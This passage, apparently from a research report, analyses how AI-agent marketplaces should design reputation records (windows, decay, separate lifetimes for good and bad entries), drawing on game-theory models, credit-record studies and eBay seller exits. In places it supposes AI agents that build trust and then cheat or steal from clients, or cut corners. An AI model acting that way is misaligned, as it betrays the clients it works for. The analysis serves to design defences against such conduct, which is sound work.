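If the window counts days, the agent can wait it out without doing any honest work. It still loses the income it would have earned, so the inequality still applies, but the loss now depends on how busy the agent was. A 30-day window costs an agent the income from 300 jobs if it does ten a day, but from only about four if it does one a week. The loss is also smaller if the agent can work elsewhere. If it can earn 0.8 a round in another marketplace instead of 1, each round of exclusion costs it only 0.2. At δ = 0.99, even permanent exclusion then costs 19.8, so no window would deter a defection that gains 20.

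Clients also learn nothing new about an agent while its bad ratings fade. On Cairn, a platform for rating AI agents and tools where scores fade with elapsed time, an agent with 30 ratings of zero has a score of 0.07. After about 15 days with no ratings, its score is back up to 0.46, the same as that of a newcomer with a single bad rating. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that turned bad after a run of correct answers and found a repeating cycle. Other agents stopped using the offender, the evidence against it decayed, they gradually started using it again, and the platform had to detect it again. Cairn limits the danger by leaving entities with little recent evidence out of its recommendations, so it treats an offender whose ratings have faded as unknown rather than trustworthy.

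Cutting the offender off completely can make bad agents harder to identify. In the same simulations, agents that used only peers above a fixed score and confidence level stopped producing new ratings for the rest. The platform's accuracy at identifying agents that always answered wrongly was then 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 under a rule that favoured higher scores without excluding anyone.

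*Deliberative Curation* uses a compromise in which an idle agent keeps its average score while the evidence behind it shrinks. Waiting doesn't improve a bad score, but it makes the score easier to repair. For example, five honest contributions would raise an agent's Beta score from 3/22, or 0.14, to 0.30. If the agent first waits until its evidence has shrunk to a tenth, the same five contributions raise it to 0.74.

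*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ties recovery more closely to conduct. The system combines the answers of several AI agents that debate the same question, and it keeps a record of each agent's suspicious behaviour. To earn the full reduction in that record, an agent must repeatedly give acceptable answers as well as wait. Every agent answers every question, but the system chooses which answers to count and how heavily to weigh them. A distrusted agent can therefore regain trust without anyone having to rely on it in the meantime. In a marketplace where each job goes to a single agent, some client has to risk hiring the offender before its record can improve.

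## Can a shorter memory make an opportunist behave better?

The deterrence calculation in the previous section favours long records, because the longer a defection stays on record, the more future income the defector loses. But the calculation mostly assumes that clients will refuse a defector. If clients decide for themselves whom to trust, a longer record can make them less willing to punish, and an opportunist may then behave worse. Whether this happens depends on what clients can see in the record and on whether cheating becomes more tempting as trust grows.

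### What a full record guarantees

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine provided the standard benchmark in 1989. In their model, an agent meets a new client each round, there is no known last round, and every client sees everything the agent has ever done. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) illustrates the result with a firm that chooses between high and low effort. Each customer buys either a standard product or a customised one, which is worth buying only if high effort is more likely than not. If the customer buys the customised product, the firm earns 2 from high effort and 3 from low effort. If the customer buys the standard product, it earns 0 from high effort and 1 from low effort.

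Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is a commitment type, and a strategic firm makes a high effort in every round. A customer is wary only if she puts the chance of high effort at one-half or less. When a customer is wary, seeing high effort therefore at least doubles the firm's reputation (the probability that it is a commitment type), by Bayes' rule. Six doublings raise it from 1% to 64%, after which no customer has reason to be wary. The firm therefore meets at most six wary customers, and at δ = 0.99 its average payoff is at least 1.88 out of a possible 2. This bound holds in every equilibrium, and a more patient firm loses less.

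However, this guarantees only what the firm can earn by being honest, and another strategy may earn just as much. Pei cites a result on how often a patient agent can cheat when clients see its full record. If clients need an 80% chance of high effort before they trust the agent, and cheating a trusting client raises its profit by half, there are equilibria in which the agent cheats in about 27% of rounds.

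The guarantee also requires clients to see how the agent behaves even when they are wary. In the trust game, a client who refuses to trust the agent learns nothing about its behavior. Mailath and Samuelson show that the guarantee then disappears, because in one equilibrium nobody ever buys, so the firm never gets a chance to prove itself.

### How noise wears out a reputation

In real markets, good work sometimes gets a bad rating and cheating sometimes gets a good one. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that this noise eventually destroys a strategic agent's reputation. Given a long enough history, clients become almost certain that the agent is not a commitment type.

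Their proof starts from the assumption that clients stay unsure forever. Clients must then expect both types to behave alike, since any lasting difference would show up in the ratings. They would therefore keep trusting the agent whatever its next few ratings were. The agent would eventually realise that bad ratings no longer hurt it, and it would start to cheat. The two types would then behave differently, which contradicts the assumption.

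Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee still holds because it covers the agent's total payoff, in which the distant future counts for little. In an example from Mailath and Samuelson, high effort produces a good rating two-thirds of the time and low effort one-third. If there are no commitment types, the firm makes a low effort in every round and earns 1. If there is a small chance that the firm is a commitment type, a patient firm can expect more than 1.75, yet in some equilibria it almost certainly ends up making a low effort forever. That late period matters to the customers who arrive then, even though it barely affects the firm's total payoff.

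A record that forgets can prevent this decline. In 2011 Mehmet Ekmekci replaced the full history with a rating system that has a finite number of ratings and a rule for moving between them. In *Community Enforcement of Trust*, an earlier version of their paper on bounded memory, Bhaskar and Thomas (2018) credit him with showing that such a system can sustain reputations that would fade under unlimited memory. According to Pei, a well-designed system has an equilibrium in which a patient agent makes an effort in almost every round. A finite scale limits how much evidence can build up against an agent, so the agent always has some reputation left to protect. The system may also have worse equilibria.

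A lasting reputation can also be bad for clients. Monte's *Learning under Bounded Memory* (2009) describes a policy maker whose adviser is either loyal but sometimes mistaken, or has interests exactly opposite to the policy maker's. With unlimited memory, the policy maker eventually learns which kind of adviser it is. A policy maker who can hold only a fixed number of distinct impressions may never learn anything about the adviser's type if the loyal type makes enough mistakes. A hostile adviser then keeps its reputation and can continue to mislead the policy maker.

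### When clients see exactly what happened

Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, study clients who see exactly what an agent did in each of the last K rounds but nothing earlier. The more clients entrust to a strategic agent, the more it gains by cheating. The agent repeatedly builds up trust, exploits it and starts again. Clients who see a defection in those K rounds know the agent is an opportunist, but they still trust it, and they trust it more as the defection gets older.

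A simple example, separate from Liu and Skrzypacz's model, shows why this can be sensible. An agent can earn 10% of a job's value by working honestly, or steal the whole value. Its discount factor is 0.9, the window covers four jobs, and clients who see a clean window offer it a job worth $100. After a theft, the agent needs four honest jobs to clear its record.

| Honest jobs since the last theft | Value of the next job | What the agent does |
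|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | Honest work |
| 1 | $40 | Honest work |
| 2 | $60 | Honest work |
| 3 | $80 | Honest work |
| 4 (clean window) | $100 | Steals the money |

The first four values are the largest jobs that the agent would do honestly at each stage. With one job left before the $100 job, it won't steal $80 because it would then have to rebuild its record from the start. All four clients get honest work even though they know that the agent is a thief. But each of them also helps to clean its record, and the fifth client loses $100. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble, in which informed clients benefit from the agent's growing reputation and add to it, at the expense of uninformed clients who come later.

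The fifth client may have good reason to take the risk. If half of all agents are commitment types, an agent with a clean window has an 83% chance of being one, because a thief has a clean window only one round in five. A client who gains half the job's value from honest work and loses all of it in a theft needs only a 67% chance of honesty to break even.

In this example, a longer window makes thefts less frequent. It also makes a clean record better evidence of honesty, because thieves have clean records less often. If only 10% of agents were commitment types, the window would have to cover more than 17 jobs for the same client to accept the risk. Liu and Skrzypacz's own result also favors long records. As Pei reports it, once the window is long enough, a patient agent can secure nearly the payoff of steady honesty in every equilibrium. The required length depends on the share of commitment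 types.

### Hiding the dates, and what it costs

In Bhaskar and Thomas's model, every agent is strategic, and exact records destroy all trust, as the previous section explained. Liu and Skrzypacz's market avoids that outcome because some of its agents are commitment types, which always behave well, so clients have a reason to value a clean recent record.

Bhaskar and Thomas's remedy is to tell clients only whether an agent has defaulted within the window. This can require excluding defaulters for much longer than deterrence alone would. Suppose an agent earns 1 on average from honest work and 3 from cheating, fails through bad luck 5% of the time, and has a δ of 0.9. By their formulas, three rounds of exclusion are enough to keep an agent with a clean label honest.

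A client who sees a bad label can't tell whether the agent has one, two or three rounds of exclusion left. Only an agent with one round left would do the job honestly, so the chance of honest work is one-third. If the client would lose as much from a betrayal as it would gain from honest work, it needs a chance of at least one-half, so it refuses. If it would lose only a quarter as much, a chance of one-fifth is enough, so it hires the agent and the exclusion fails. The window would have to cover 56 rounds before such clients refused every agent with a bad label.

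Bhaskar and Thomas found a way to avoid such long exclusions when deals are very profitable for clients. If clients sometimes hire agents with bad labels, many of those agents cheat and have to start their exclusion again. Recent cheats then make up a larger share of the agents with bad labels, which gives clients more reason to be wary of them. The exclusion then only has to be long enough to deter cheating, but clients may earn little overall because so many agents have bad labels.

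Another solution is to make agents apply for each job at a small cost. Among agents with bad labels, those that plan to cheat have the most to gain from applying, so clients can treat an application from an agent with a bad label as a warning.

### When clients see only totals

Pei finds the clearest case for a short memory. Clients see how often an agent cheated in the last K rounds, but not when it cheated or how long it has been in business. Some agents are commitment types. The payoffs below come from the product-choice game in the 2023 version of Pei's paper, with the agent's payoff first. A wary client still deals with the agent, perhaps by buying a cheaper version of the product, so the agent's effort goes on its record either way.

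| | Client trusts | Client is wary |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 1, 1 | −c_N, x |
| Low effort (cheating) | 1 + c_T, −x | 0, 0 |

The agent gains c_T by cheating a trusting client and c_N by cheating a wary one. Pei assumes that c_T is smaller than c_N, so cheating is less tempting when the client trusts the agent. If the chance of high effort is h, a trusting client gets h − (1 − h)x on average and a wary one gets hx, where x is between 0 and 1. A client therefore does at least as well by trusting the agent when h is at least x.

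Now suppose that clients expect a strategic agent to cheat once every K rounds. Every full window then contains exactly one defection. A client who sees the defection knows that the agent is strategic, but not where it is in its cycle, so the client puts the chance of cheating in the current round at about 1/K. The client still trusts the agent if 1 − 1/K is at least x. In that case the agent loses nothing by defecting, so it keeps cheating once every K rounds, as clients expect.

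If x = 0.8, a window of four rounds prevents this. The chance of high effort would be only 75%, so clients would be wary of an agent with one defection, and the agent would do better to stay honest. With a window of five rounds, the chance is exactly 80%, which is just enough for trust. This matches the cutoff in Pei's Theorem 2, which for this game is 1/(1 − x) rounded up to a whole number, or 1/0.2 = 5 here.

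Below the cutoff, a patient strategic agent puts in high effort in almost every round of every equilibrium, and clients do almost as well as possible. At or above it, there is always an equilibrium in which a patient agent keeps cheating. Longer windows can allow more cheating, as the table shows for x = 0.8.

| Window (K) | Defections per window that clients tolerate | Share of rounds with cheating | Client's average payoff |
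|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | Almost 0% | Almost 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 9 | 1 | 11% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 500 | 100 | 20% | 0.64 |

The figures for windows of five or more describe possible equilibria, and clients may do better in other equilibria. The loss doesn't grow steadily with K, because defections come in whole numbers. A nine-round window allows only one defection, since two would bring the chance of high effort below 80%.

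### Why even one round can be enough

A one-round window can deter cheating in Pei's model because the agent loses more by repairing its record than it gains by cheating. Cheating a trusting client gains the agent c_T. To restore its record, it must then make a high effort for a wary client, for a payoff of −c_N instead of the 1 it would have earned from a trusting client. Because c_N is larger than c_T, a patient agent loses overall.

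For longer windows, Pei proves that a strategic agent never gains by exploiting a clean record and later restoring it. If one agent has a clean window and another's only defection is about to expire, both will have a clean window next round if they are honest now, and one fresh defection if they cheat. Since the same choice gives both agents the same future, only their current payoffs can make them choose differently, and cheating is less tempting for the agent whom clients trust more.

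So if clients trust the agent with the clean window more, it can't be worthwhile for that agent to cheat while the other one rebuilds. If they trust the agent with one defection at least as much, rebuilding isn't worth the effort, because clients can't see the defection's date and would treat that agent equally well however old the defection was.

A strategic agent therefore exploits a clean window at most once, and clients can take a clean window as strong evidence about the next round, provided the agent is likely to stay in the market for a long time. With x = 0.8 and a 1% chance of a commitment type, Pei's bound guarantees clients' trust in a clean window only when the agent expects to last about 500 rounds or more. Without any commitment types, there is an equilibrium in which the agent always cheats and clients are always wary, whatever the window.

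Pei's results also hold if the record is slightly noisy or if a few clients know the exact order of events. But they might not hold on a platform that shows every client when an agent started trading, because clients could then work out when the agent's next defection was due.

Hiding the type of defection can also help. Suppose an agent can deliver late or steal, and the record lists the two separately. Clients might tolerate one late delivery per window, so the agent could deliver late once per window and keep their trust. If the record shows only the number of fully honest jobs, an agent that isn't going to be honest might as well steal. Clients expect this, so they are less forgiving. Pei shows that publishing only the number of fully honest jobs gives clients the best protection against a bad equilibrium.

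### Which assumptions fit an AI agent?

Pei's model differs from Liu and Skrzypacz's in two ways. Pei's clients see totals instead of the exact order, and higher trust makes cheating less tempting, whereas in Liu and Skrzypacz's model it makes cheating more tempting. Pei also changes each assumption separately, and the table shows what happens to a patient agent in each case.

| | Clients see only totals | Clients see the exact order |
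|---|---|---|
| Cheating is less tempting when trust is high | The agent never rebuilds a clean record after exploiting it, and clients do well in every equilibrium if K is below the cutoff | A good equilibrium always exists, but with a long window and few commitment types there are also bad ones with cycles |
| Cheating is more tempting when trust is high | Cycles can pay, and there are bad equilibria if the temptation is large enough and commitment types are rare | Cycles occur in every equilibrium that Liu and Skrzypacz consider |

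The bottom row better fits an AI agent that gets larger jobs as trust grows. The bookkeeping agent in the first section could take $20 from a wary client and $50,000 from a trusting one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes looser limits for agents with a high reputation, which would create the same pattern.

Pei's assumption better fits an agent that might cut corners. A client who trusts an agent may give it better access to documents and clearer instructions. Honest work then takes less effort, so the agent saves less by cutting corners. A marketplace could also make the assumption more accurate by not giving agents more valuable jobs as their reputations grow, although it would lose some of the benefit of knowing whom to trust.

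The case for a short memory weakens as the temptation grows. When clients see only totals and commitment types are rare, Pei finds bad equilibria whenever 1 + c_T is greater than K(1 + c_N). With c_N = 0.5, this happens once c_T exceeds 0.5 for a one-round window, 5 for a four-round window and 29 for a 20-round window. These gains are multiples of the profit on one honest job for a trusting client, and the bookkeeping agent's theft was worth at least 2,500 times that profit. A longer window at least rules out this kind of bad equilibrium for a wider range of temptations.

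A platform may therefore need a window long enough to deter the agent but short enough to keep clients wary after a defection. Such a window may not exist. If a client needs a 95% chance of honesty before trusting an agent, the cutoff by Pei's formula is 20 rounds, so the window can cover at most 19. But by the basic deterrence inequality, deterring a theft worth 20 honest jobs requires at least 21 rounds. These limits come from different models, so combining them gives only a rough guide.

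### Windows compared with decay

Most of these models use a window, but a similar analysis works for decay. The main difference is that a decaying score can reveal when a defection happened. Suppose an agent with a long and otherwise flawless record defects once. With a window of 20 jobs, its score is 95% as long as the defection is in the window, so clients can't tell whether it cheated on its last job or 19 jobs ago. With a half-life of 20 jobs, the score is 96.6% just after the defection, 98.3% after 20 more jobs and 99.1% after 40. A client who knows there was only one defection can work out from the score how many jobs ago it happened.

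This would prevent an agent from cheating on a fixed schedule, as in Pei's example, because clients could see when the next defection was due. But clients could also see when an agent had nearly recovered and offer it larger jobs, as in a reputation bubble. The dates of several defections are harder to work out, because one recent failure can lower the score as much as two older ones.

Under decay, a defection never fully expires, so Bhaskar and Thomas's unravelling has no expiry date to start from, but rounding can create one. If the platform rounds scores to the nearest whole per cent, the same agent's score is 97% for nine jobs, 98% for the next 15, 99% for the next 32 and then 100%. The defection has in effect expired after 56 jobs, and clients can tell from the score roughly how many of those jobs remain. A platform could hide this by telling clients only whether the agent's decayed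 score is above a threshold.

### When the agent controls what clients forget

In some markets, an agent can remove entries from its own record, as when a seller bribes or threatens buyers into withdrawing bad reviews. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) studies an agent that can erase each action from its record just after taking it, at a cost lower than what it gains by cheating. Clients see only the remaining entries and don't know how many are missing or how old the agent is.

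A strategic agent still does some honest work, because clients trust it more as its good record grows. But a short good record could now belong to a new honest agent or to an old opportunist that has erased most of its history. The longer agents stay in the market, the more old opportunists have short records, and the longer a record has to be before clients fully trust the agent.

If agents stay long enough, an opportunist earns almost nothing from its reputation, even when opportunists are rare. Clients do about as well as they would if they could identify every opportunist and knew that it would cheat. An honest agent has to build a long record to distinguish itself from opportunists that have erased their bad entries.

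## Should good and bad conduct be forgotten at the same speed?

A platform could delete good ratings after a month and keep bad ones for a year, or do the reverse. Economists have argued for both approaches, using models of different markets.

### How a full record can shut a market down

In *Memory and Markets*, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021) study sellers whose quality changes over time. Each seller is either good or bad, and at random intervals its quality is redrawn at random, so it may stay the same. Each buyer pays what the product seems likely to be worth, finds out whether it is good, and leaves an honest rating. The platform decides how long to show each rating.

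Suppose a good product is worth $20 to a buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and either costs the seller $10. A seller has a chance to make a sale about once a month. It gets a new quality level every ten months on average, and the new level has a 40% chance of being good. A buyer who knows nothing about a seller expects a product worth $8. The seller needs at least $10, so there is no sale.

If the platform keeps every rating forever, a seller with a recent good rating can trade until it turns bad and a buyer reports it. Buyers then know that it was bad on that date. As time passes, the seller is more likely to have changed, so buyers' estimate of its chance of being good rises from zero towards 40%. The estimate never goes above 40%, so they never offer more than $8. The seller can't trade again even if it has become good, because it would need a sale to prove it. Sooner or later this happens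 to every seller. Of those that start out good, only about 3% would still be trading after five years.

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo prove that when the average seller is not worth buying from, keeping a full record always ends trade in the long run. If buyers would accept an average seller, trade continues whatever the platform shows.

The market fails because nobody will buy from a seller with an old bad rating. Such a purchase loses money on average, and the new rating it produces helps only later buyers. When the platform deletes the old rating, buyers take this risk without knowing it, because the seller looks like any other with an empty record.

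### Long bad records and short good ones

By Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formulas, the best policy in this example is to show a bad rating for about seven months. When the rating disappears, the seller has a 20% chance of being good, so a buyer who knew its history would offer only $4. But buyers see only an empty record, and if the platform never shows good ratings, about 80% of the sellers with empty records are good, because most of the bad ones still have a visible bad rating. Buyers therefore pay about $16, and the market survives.

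The platform can also show good ratings, but only for about seven weeks. If they last longer, so many good sellers have a visible rating that the sellers with empty records are worth less than $10 on average. Buyers then refuse anyone without a rating, and a seller whose good rating expires can't get another. Bad ratings have to last more than about two weeks, or so many bad sellers return that buyers stop trusting empty records. If bad ratings last for years, sellers that have become good wait too long to trade again.

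Good ratings have a stronger effect than bad ones. A bad rating keeps a seller out of the group with empty records for a fixed time. A good rating helps a seller make more sales, which bring more good ratings, so the seller can stay out of that group much longer than any one rating lasts. When quality hardly ever changes, showing good ratings for one extra month in this market would require bad ratings to last nearly three times as long.

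Few platforms follow this advice. In 2008 eBay based its main reputation indicator on the past year's feedback, both good and bad. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo think it should at least have considered keeping good and bad ratings for different lengths of time. Criminal records come closer to the policy they recommend, since they typically contain only bad entries and many countries limit how long others can consult them.

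### What if sellers can plan ahead?

In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's main model, sellers care only about the current sale and can't choose their quality, so a bad rating identifies a seller that has turned bad but doesn't deter anyone from cheating. Two extensions relax these assumptions.

In one, sellers are very patient and know their own quality. A seller that has become good while its bad rating is still visible may want to sell at a loss, because a satisfied buyer would reveal its quality to the platform and let it return sooner. The original result holds if sellers can't afford to do this. Otherwise, the platform has to keep the exclusion short enough that selling at a loss isn't worthwhile, which in the example means about three months instead of seven.

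In the other extension, sellers can also make a continuous, costly effort to raise the chance that their next quality level is good. Long bad records still work if effort is cheap. In the example with a three-month exclusion, full effort must cost less than about $1 a month, while a seller's average profit before that cost is about $2 a month.

Even when the model includes effort, a seller can't build up trust and then decide to cheat on a particular sale. The extensions therefore don't show that keeping bad records for a long time and good ones for a short time would deter late defection.

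### The case for forgetting defaults

Elul and Gottardi (2014), in *Bankruptcy*, give nearly the opposite advice for credit records. They favour forgetting some defaults and keeping successful repayments forever. In their model, borrowers need a new loan each period to fund a project. Safe borrowers always succeed, so a default proves that a borrower is risky. Risky borrowers sometimes fail even when they work hard, and fail more often when they don't.

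Lenders may then refuse that borrower forever. In one of Elul and Gottardi's examples, restated in dollars, a $1,000 loan pays for a project that returns either $3,000 or nothing. Hard work costs a risky borrower the equivalent of $150 and raises the chance of success from 33% to 43%. A lender that knows the borrower is risky has to ask for about $2,330 back, even if it expects hard work. That leaves the borrower about $670 after a success, so hard work adds only about $65 to its expected income, less than the $150 it costs. The lender foresees this and refuses the loan.

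If lenders were almost sure that the same borrower was safe, they would ask for little more than $1,000. Hard work would then add about $190, so the borrower would do it. Forgetting a default gives the borrower another chance to look safe, but it also weakens the penalty for defaulting. When 5% of new borrowers are safe, the best policy in this example leaves about 64% of defaults off the record. In general, forgetting defaults helps when hard work isn't too costly and there are enough safe borrowers. Forgetting repayments would only take away the good reputation that makes loans cheap.

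Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo reply that this policy would shut down the market in their model when average quality is low. Their sellers change, so a good rating goes out of date, whereas Elul and Gottardi's borrowers remain safe or risky for life, so a repayment never loses its value as evidence.

The two papers also differ in how the markets they study treat newcomers. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's low-quality market, buyers accept an empty record only if enough of the sellers with empty records are good, and long-lasting good ratings leave fewer good sellers with empty records. Elul and Gottardi's advice is for markets where lenders are already willing to fund a borrower with no history. One condition in an earlier version of *Bankruptcy* is that borrowers' average quality is "not too low".

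There is less disagreement about bad entries. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo also delete them eventually, while Elul and Gottardi find that hiding every default is best only in rather extreme cases.

For late defection, the most important distinction is between bad luck and misconduct. Elul and Gottardi show that if hard work guaranteed success, so that only misbehaviour could cause a default, forgetting defaults would never help. A deliberate theft is much closer to that kind of default than to a project that failed through bad luck. The borrowers in their model also have more reason to work hard as their reputations improve, whereas the bookkeeping agent in the first section had more to steal as clients trusted it more.

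### What borrowers did after their bad records expired

Credit laws offer a way to test what forgetting does, because a bad entry expires on a fixed date regardless of what the borrower is doing. US credit bureaus must remove a bankruptcy after ten years. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, followed about 44,000 people with a bankruptcy on their credit report and compared the year the bankruptcy disappeared with other years.

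The people whose reports were otherwise good gained most. Those between the 40th and 50th percentiles of credit scores moved up by about 19 percentiles, and their total credit card limits rose by about $1,800 more than the usual trend. People with the lowest scores gained almost nothing.

The gain in scores disappeared within a year. By 18 months after the removal, scores were lower than predicted by the original scores, which took account of the bankruptcy. At the end of the study, people whose flag was removed owed about $8,200 more than their earlier scores and debts predicted, and were more likely to be behind on payments. The extra late payment was greater in states that let bankrupt people keep more of their property. This fits the idea that some people consider what they would lose by defaulting, but the comparison between states is based on only 96 people whose flag was removed.

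Musto also suggests that bankrupts may use credit carefully in the years before the flag expires, so that they have an attractive record when it does. Careful conduct followed by heavy borrowing would look like a late defection. But the later debts are weak evidence of a plan, since people who suddenly get more credit may simply borrow more than they can manage.

Later US studies also found that people borrow more after bad entries disappear. Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney (2017), in *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals*, followed 246,000 people whose credit reports lost a flag after seven years. Their credit scores, number of credit cards, card limits and card debt all rose. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* covers a wider purge in 2017, when public records other than bankruptcies disappeared from US credit reports. For people who lost such a record,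 card limits rose by 6% and so did card debt. Among people who had no record to lose, credit shifted away from those in parts of the market where such records had been common.

Sweden cut the time that defaults stay on a borrower's record from an average of three and a half years to exactly three. Bos and Nakamura (2014), in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, found that banks then tightened their lending standards and that borrowers with the shorter record defaulted more often. But borrowers still got more credit overall, and total defaults did not rise, so Bos and Nakamura could not rule out that the shorter period was better. An earlier version of the paper reports that fewer than 27% of people defaulted again within two years after their record cleared. According to *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, each new default in Sweden restarts the three-year clock for the earlier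 ones.

The largest of these changes took place in Chile. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) studied a 2012 rule that forced credit bureaus to stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. The rule covered relatively small defaults, but the people who benefited made up about two-thirds of all borrowers in default, according to Zimmerman in *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*. In Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, Zimmerman warns that policies that restrict information often hurt the people they are meant to help. When lenders can't see who has defaulted, they have to judge a poor borrower who always repaid by the average for similar people.

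These studies show that lenders rely on the record and that some borrowers become riskier once a bad entry disappears. But in each case the law changed only how long bad entries lasted, so the results can't show what would happen if good entries expired sooner.

### Setting the two lengths separately

Forgetting bad conduct more slowly than good conduct could help deter late defection. In the report's earlier deterrence example (r = 1, G = 20, δ = 0.99), the agent gains 20 by defecting and loses only 18 from 20 rounds of exclusion, which is too little to deter it. If the platform keeps bad entries for 200 rounds and changes nothing else, the agent loses about 86.

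Clients entrust more to an agent with a longer good record. If an agent had 20 good entries and no bad ones, a client who takes the Beta score at face value would risk up to $21 for every dollar they expected to gain from an honest job. With 200 good entries and still no bad ones, the client would risk up to $201. The table combines the two settings.

| Good entries last | Bad entries last | Most a client would risk per $1 of gain, with a clean record | Agent's loss from one defection |
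|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds | 20 rounds | $21 | 18 |
| 200 rounds | 200 rounds | $201 | 86 |
| 200 rounds | 20 rounds | $201 | 18 |
| 20 rounds | 200 rounds | $21 | 86 |

Keeping good records for a long time and bad ones for a short time, the direction Elul and Gottardi favour for credit, is the worst combination here, because the agent can attract large jobs and loses little by betraying a client. The reverse limits the trust the agent can build up and keeps the penalty for betrayal high. It also makes a betrayal more visible, because fewer good entries dilute it.

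Remembering bad conduct for a long time deters only an agent that values its future income. It does nothing against an agent that is about to leave or can start again under a new name. Forgetting good conduct quickly can still limit what such an agent steals, as long as clients take the score at face value.

The loss of 86 also depends on clients refusing the agent for all 200 rounds. Clients may start trusting it again as the entry gets close to expiring, or decide that one defection in 200 rounds is tolerable.

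Operators of AI agents may also resist having records of good conduct deleted quickly. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo make a similar point about Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove old links about them. People have a reason to request the removal of bad information but not good information.

If bad records are kept for a long time, accidental and false entries last just as long as deserved ones. An agent that never cheats but fails by accident on 1% of its jobs will complete about 100 jobs between exclusions if clients refuse any agent with a visible bad entry. If each exclusion lasts 20 rounds, the agent can work 83% of the time, but if each lasts 200 rounds, it can work only a third of the time. A false complaint from a rival would also cost it 86 rounds' income under the 200-round exclusion, compared with 18 under the 20-round one. A platform could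 keep long records only for proven theft and delete records of botched jobs sooner, but a dishonest agent would then have a reason to make its thefts look like accidents.

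## What do online sellers do before they leave a marketplace?

A seller who is about to leave a marketplace won't have later sales that a bad rating could hurt. If sellers take advantage of this, their ratings should get worse just before they leave. Sellers' ratings on eBay did get worse then, but the reason is harder to establish.

### Following 819 sellers on eBay

In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006) reconstructed the rating histories of 819 eBay sellers, which they could do because eBay published every comment a seller had ever received. They found the sellers between October 2002 and March 2003 through auctions of four standard items: a gold coin, a set of silver coins, an IBM laptop and a Beanie Baby toy.

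eBay kept the prices of old sales only briefly, so the histories contain ratings but no prices. Cabral and Hortaçsu used the number of ratings as a stand-in for the number of sales. Buyers had rated about 41% of the sales that they could check, and neither a seller's size nor its share of negatives made a measurable difference to whether a buyer left a rating. They also counted neutral ratings as negative, because eBay users seemed to read them that way. The median seller had 397 positive ratings and one negative.

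### After the first bad rating

A seller's first negative rating turned 5% growth in weekly sales into an 8% decline, according to the published version of the study, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010). Later negative ratings had much less effect.

Worsening service might cause both a seller's bad rating and their lower sales. To rule this out, Cabral and Hortaçsu looked at 41 sellers whose first negative rating was a mistake, in which the buyer chose the wrong rating but left a comment like "Good transaction." These sellers' weekly sales growth still fell, from about +14% to −12%. The rating itself must have caused the drop, either because buyers stayed away or because sellers expected them to and listed fewer items.

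The next bad rating also came sooner. Sellers with at least two negatives received the first after 241 rated sales on average, and the second after another 189. Buyers might simply have become readier to complain once someone else had, so Cabral and Hortaçsu checked several versions of that explanation:

- Sellers answered about 40% of negative ratings with a negative of their own, which could discourage complaints. But they were no more likely to retaliate against the first negative than against later ones.
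- The buyers who left first negatives were no more critical of other sellers than the buyers who left second ones.
- A student who read pairs of comments without knowing their order judged the second one nastier 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.
- First and second complaints were about much the same problems.

They concluded that the sellers' behaviour had changed. Sellers make some effort to protect a spotless record and try less hard once they have lost it.

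This could be an argument for forgetting. eBay kept negative ratings in a seller's history, so a seller who received one could never regain a clean record. A window that dropped old ratings would make that possible and might restore the seller's effort, but it would also give opportunists a clean record to exploit. The eBay histories can't show which effect is larger, because no seller's negative ratings expired.

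### The last 25 sales

In January 2004 Cabral and Hortaçsu checked which sellers were still in business. They found 152 that had made no transactions for 45 days, including the Christmas rush, and another 104 whose names eBay no longer recognised. They counted both groups, 31% of the sample, as exits. Sellers with few positive ratings were the most likely to leave.

Among the departed sellers whose records were still available, negative ratings made up 4.38% of the ratings for their last 25 sales, compared with 1.61% over their whole careers. The rate nearly tripled but was still low. The average seller had about 1.1 negatives in the last 25 sales, compared with the 0.4 expected at the career rate.

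A few sellers' ratings worsened far more before they left. In one extreme case, a seller with 22,755 positive ratings received 11 negatives in its last 25 sales, or 44%, compared with 0.6% over its career.

The average may understate how much sellers cheated before they left. It leaves out the 104 sellers whose names had become invalid, a group that could well include sellers eBay had expelled for fraud. Sellers that had cheated and disappeared before October 2002 never entered the sample.

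### Planned exits and bad luck

A seller may decide to leave and then cheat because its rating no longer matters. Or it may run into trouble, serve its customers badly and give up as complaints mount. Cabral and Hortaçsu give the example of a seller that has to move farther from its shipping depot. No trust record, long or short, could have deterred that seller, because it never chose to cheat.

The complaints could even increase without any change in the seller's conduct. If unlucky runs make sellers quit, their last 25 ratings will look worse than their career average. Luck could explain some of the rise from 1.61% to 4.38%, but not 11 negatives in 25 sales for a seller that normally had fewer than one in 100. That seller's service must have changed, whether by choice or not.

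Sellers' earlier records can help tell planned exits from bad luck. Cabral and Hortaçsu defined an exit as opportunistic if the share of negatives in the last 25 sales was more than twice the seller's career share. Sellers that already had more negatives in May 2003 were more likely to leave this way, but the number of positives made no clear difference.

If most of these sellers had built good reputations in order to exploit them, their earlier records should have been unusually clean. The pattern looks more like a long decline, although an opportunist might also decide to cheat and leave once its record is no longer worth protecting. Price data would help distinguish the two explanations, because a seller planning a late defection would probably save it for expensive items, but the histories don't include prices. Cabral and Hortaçsu mention anecdotal evidence that many sellers cheat and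 leave on purpose, and they call for more research to separate the two explanations.

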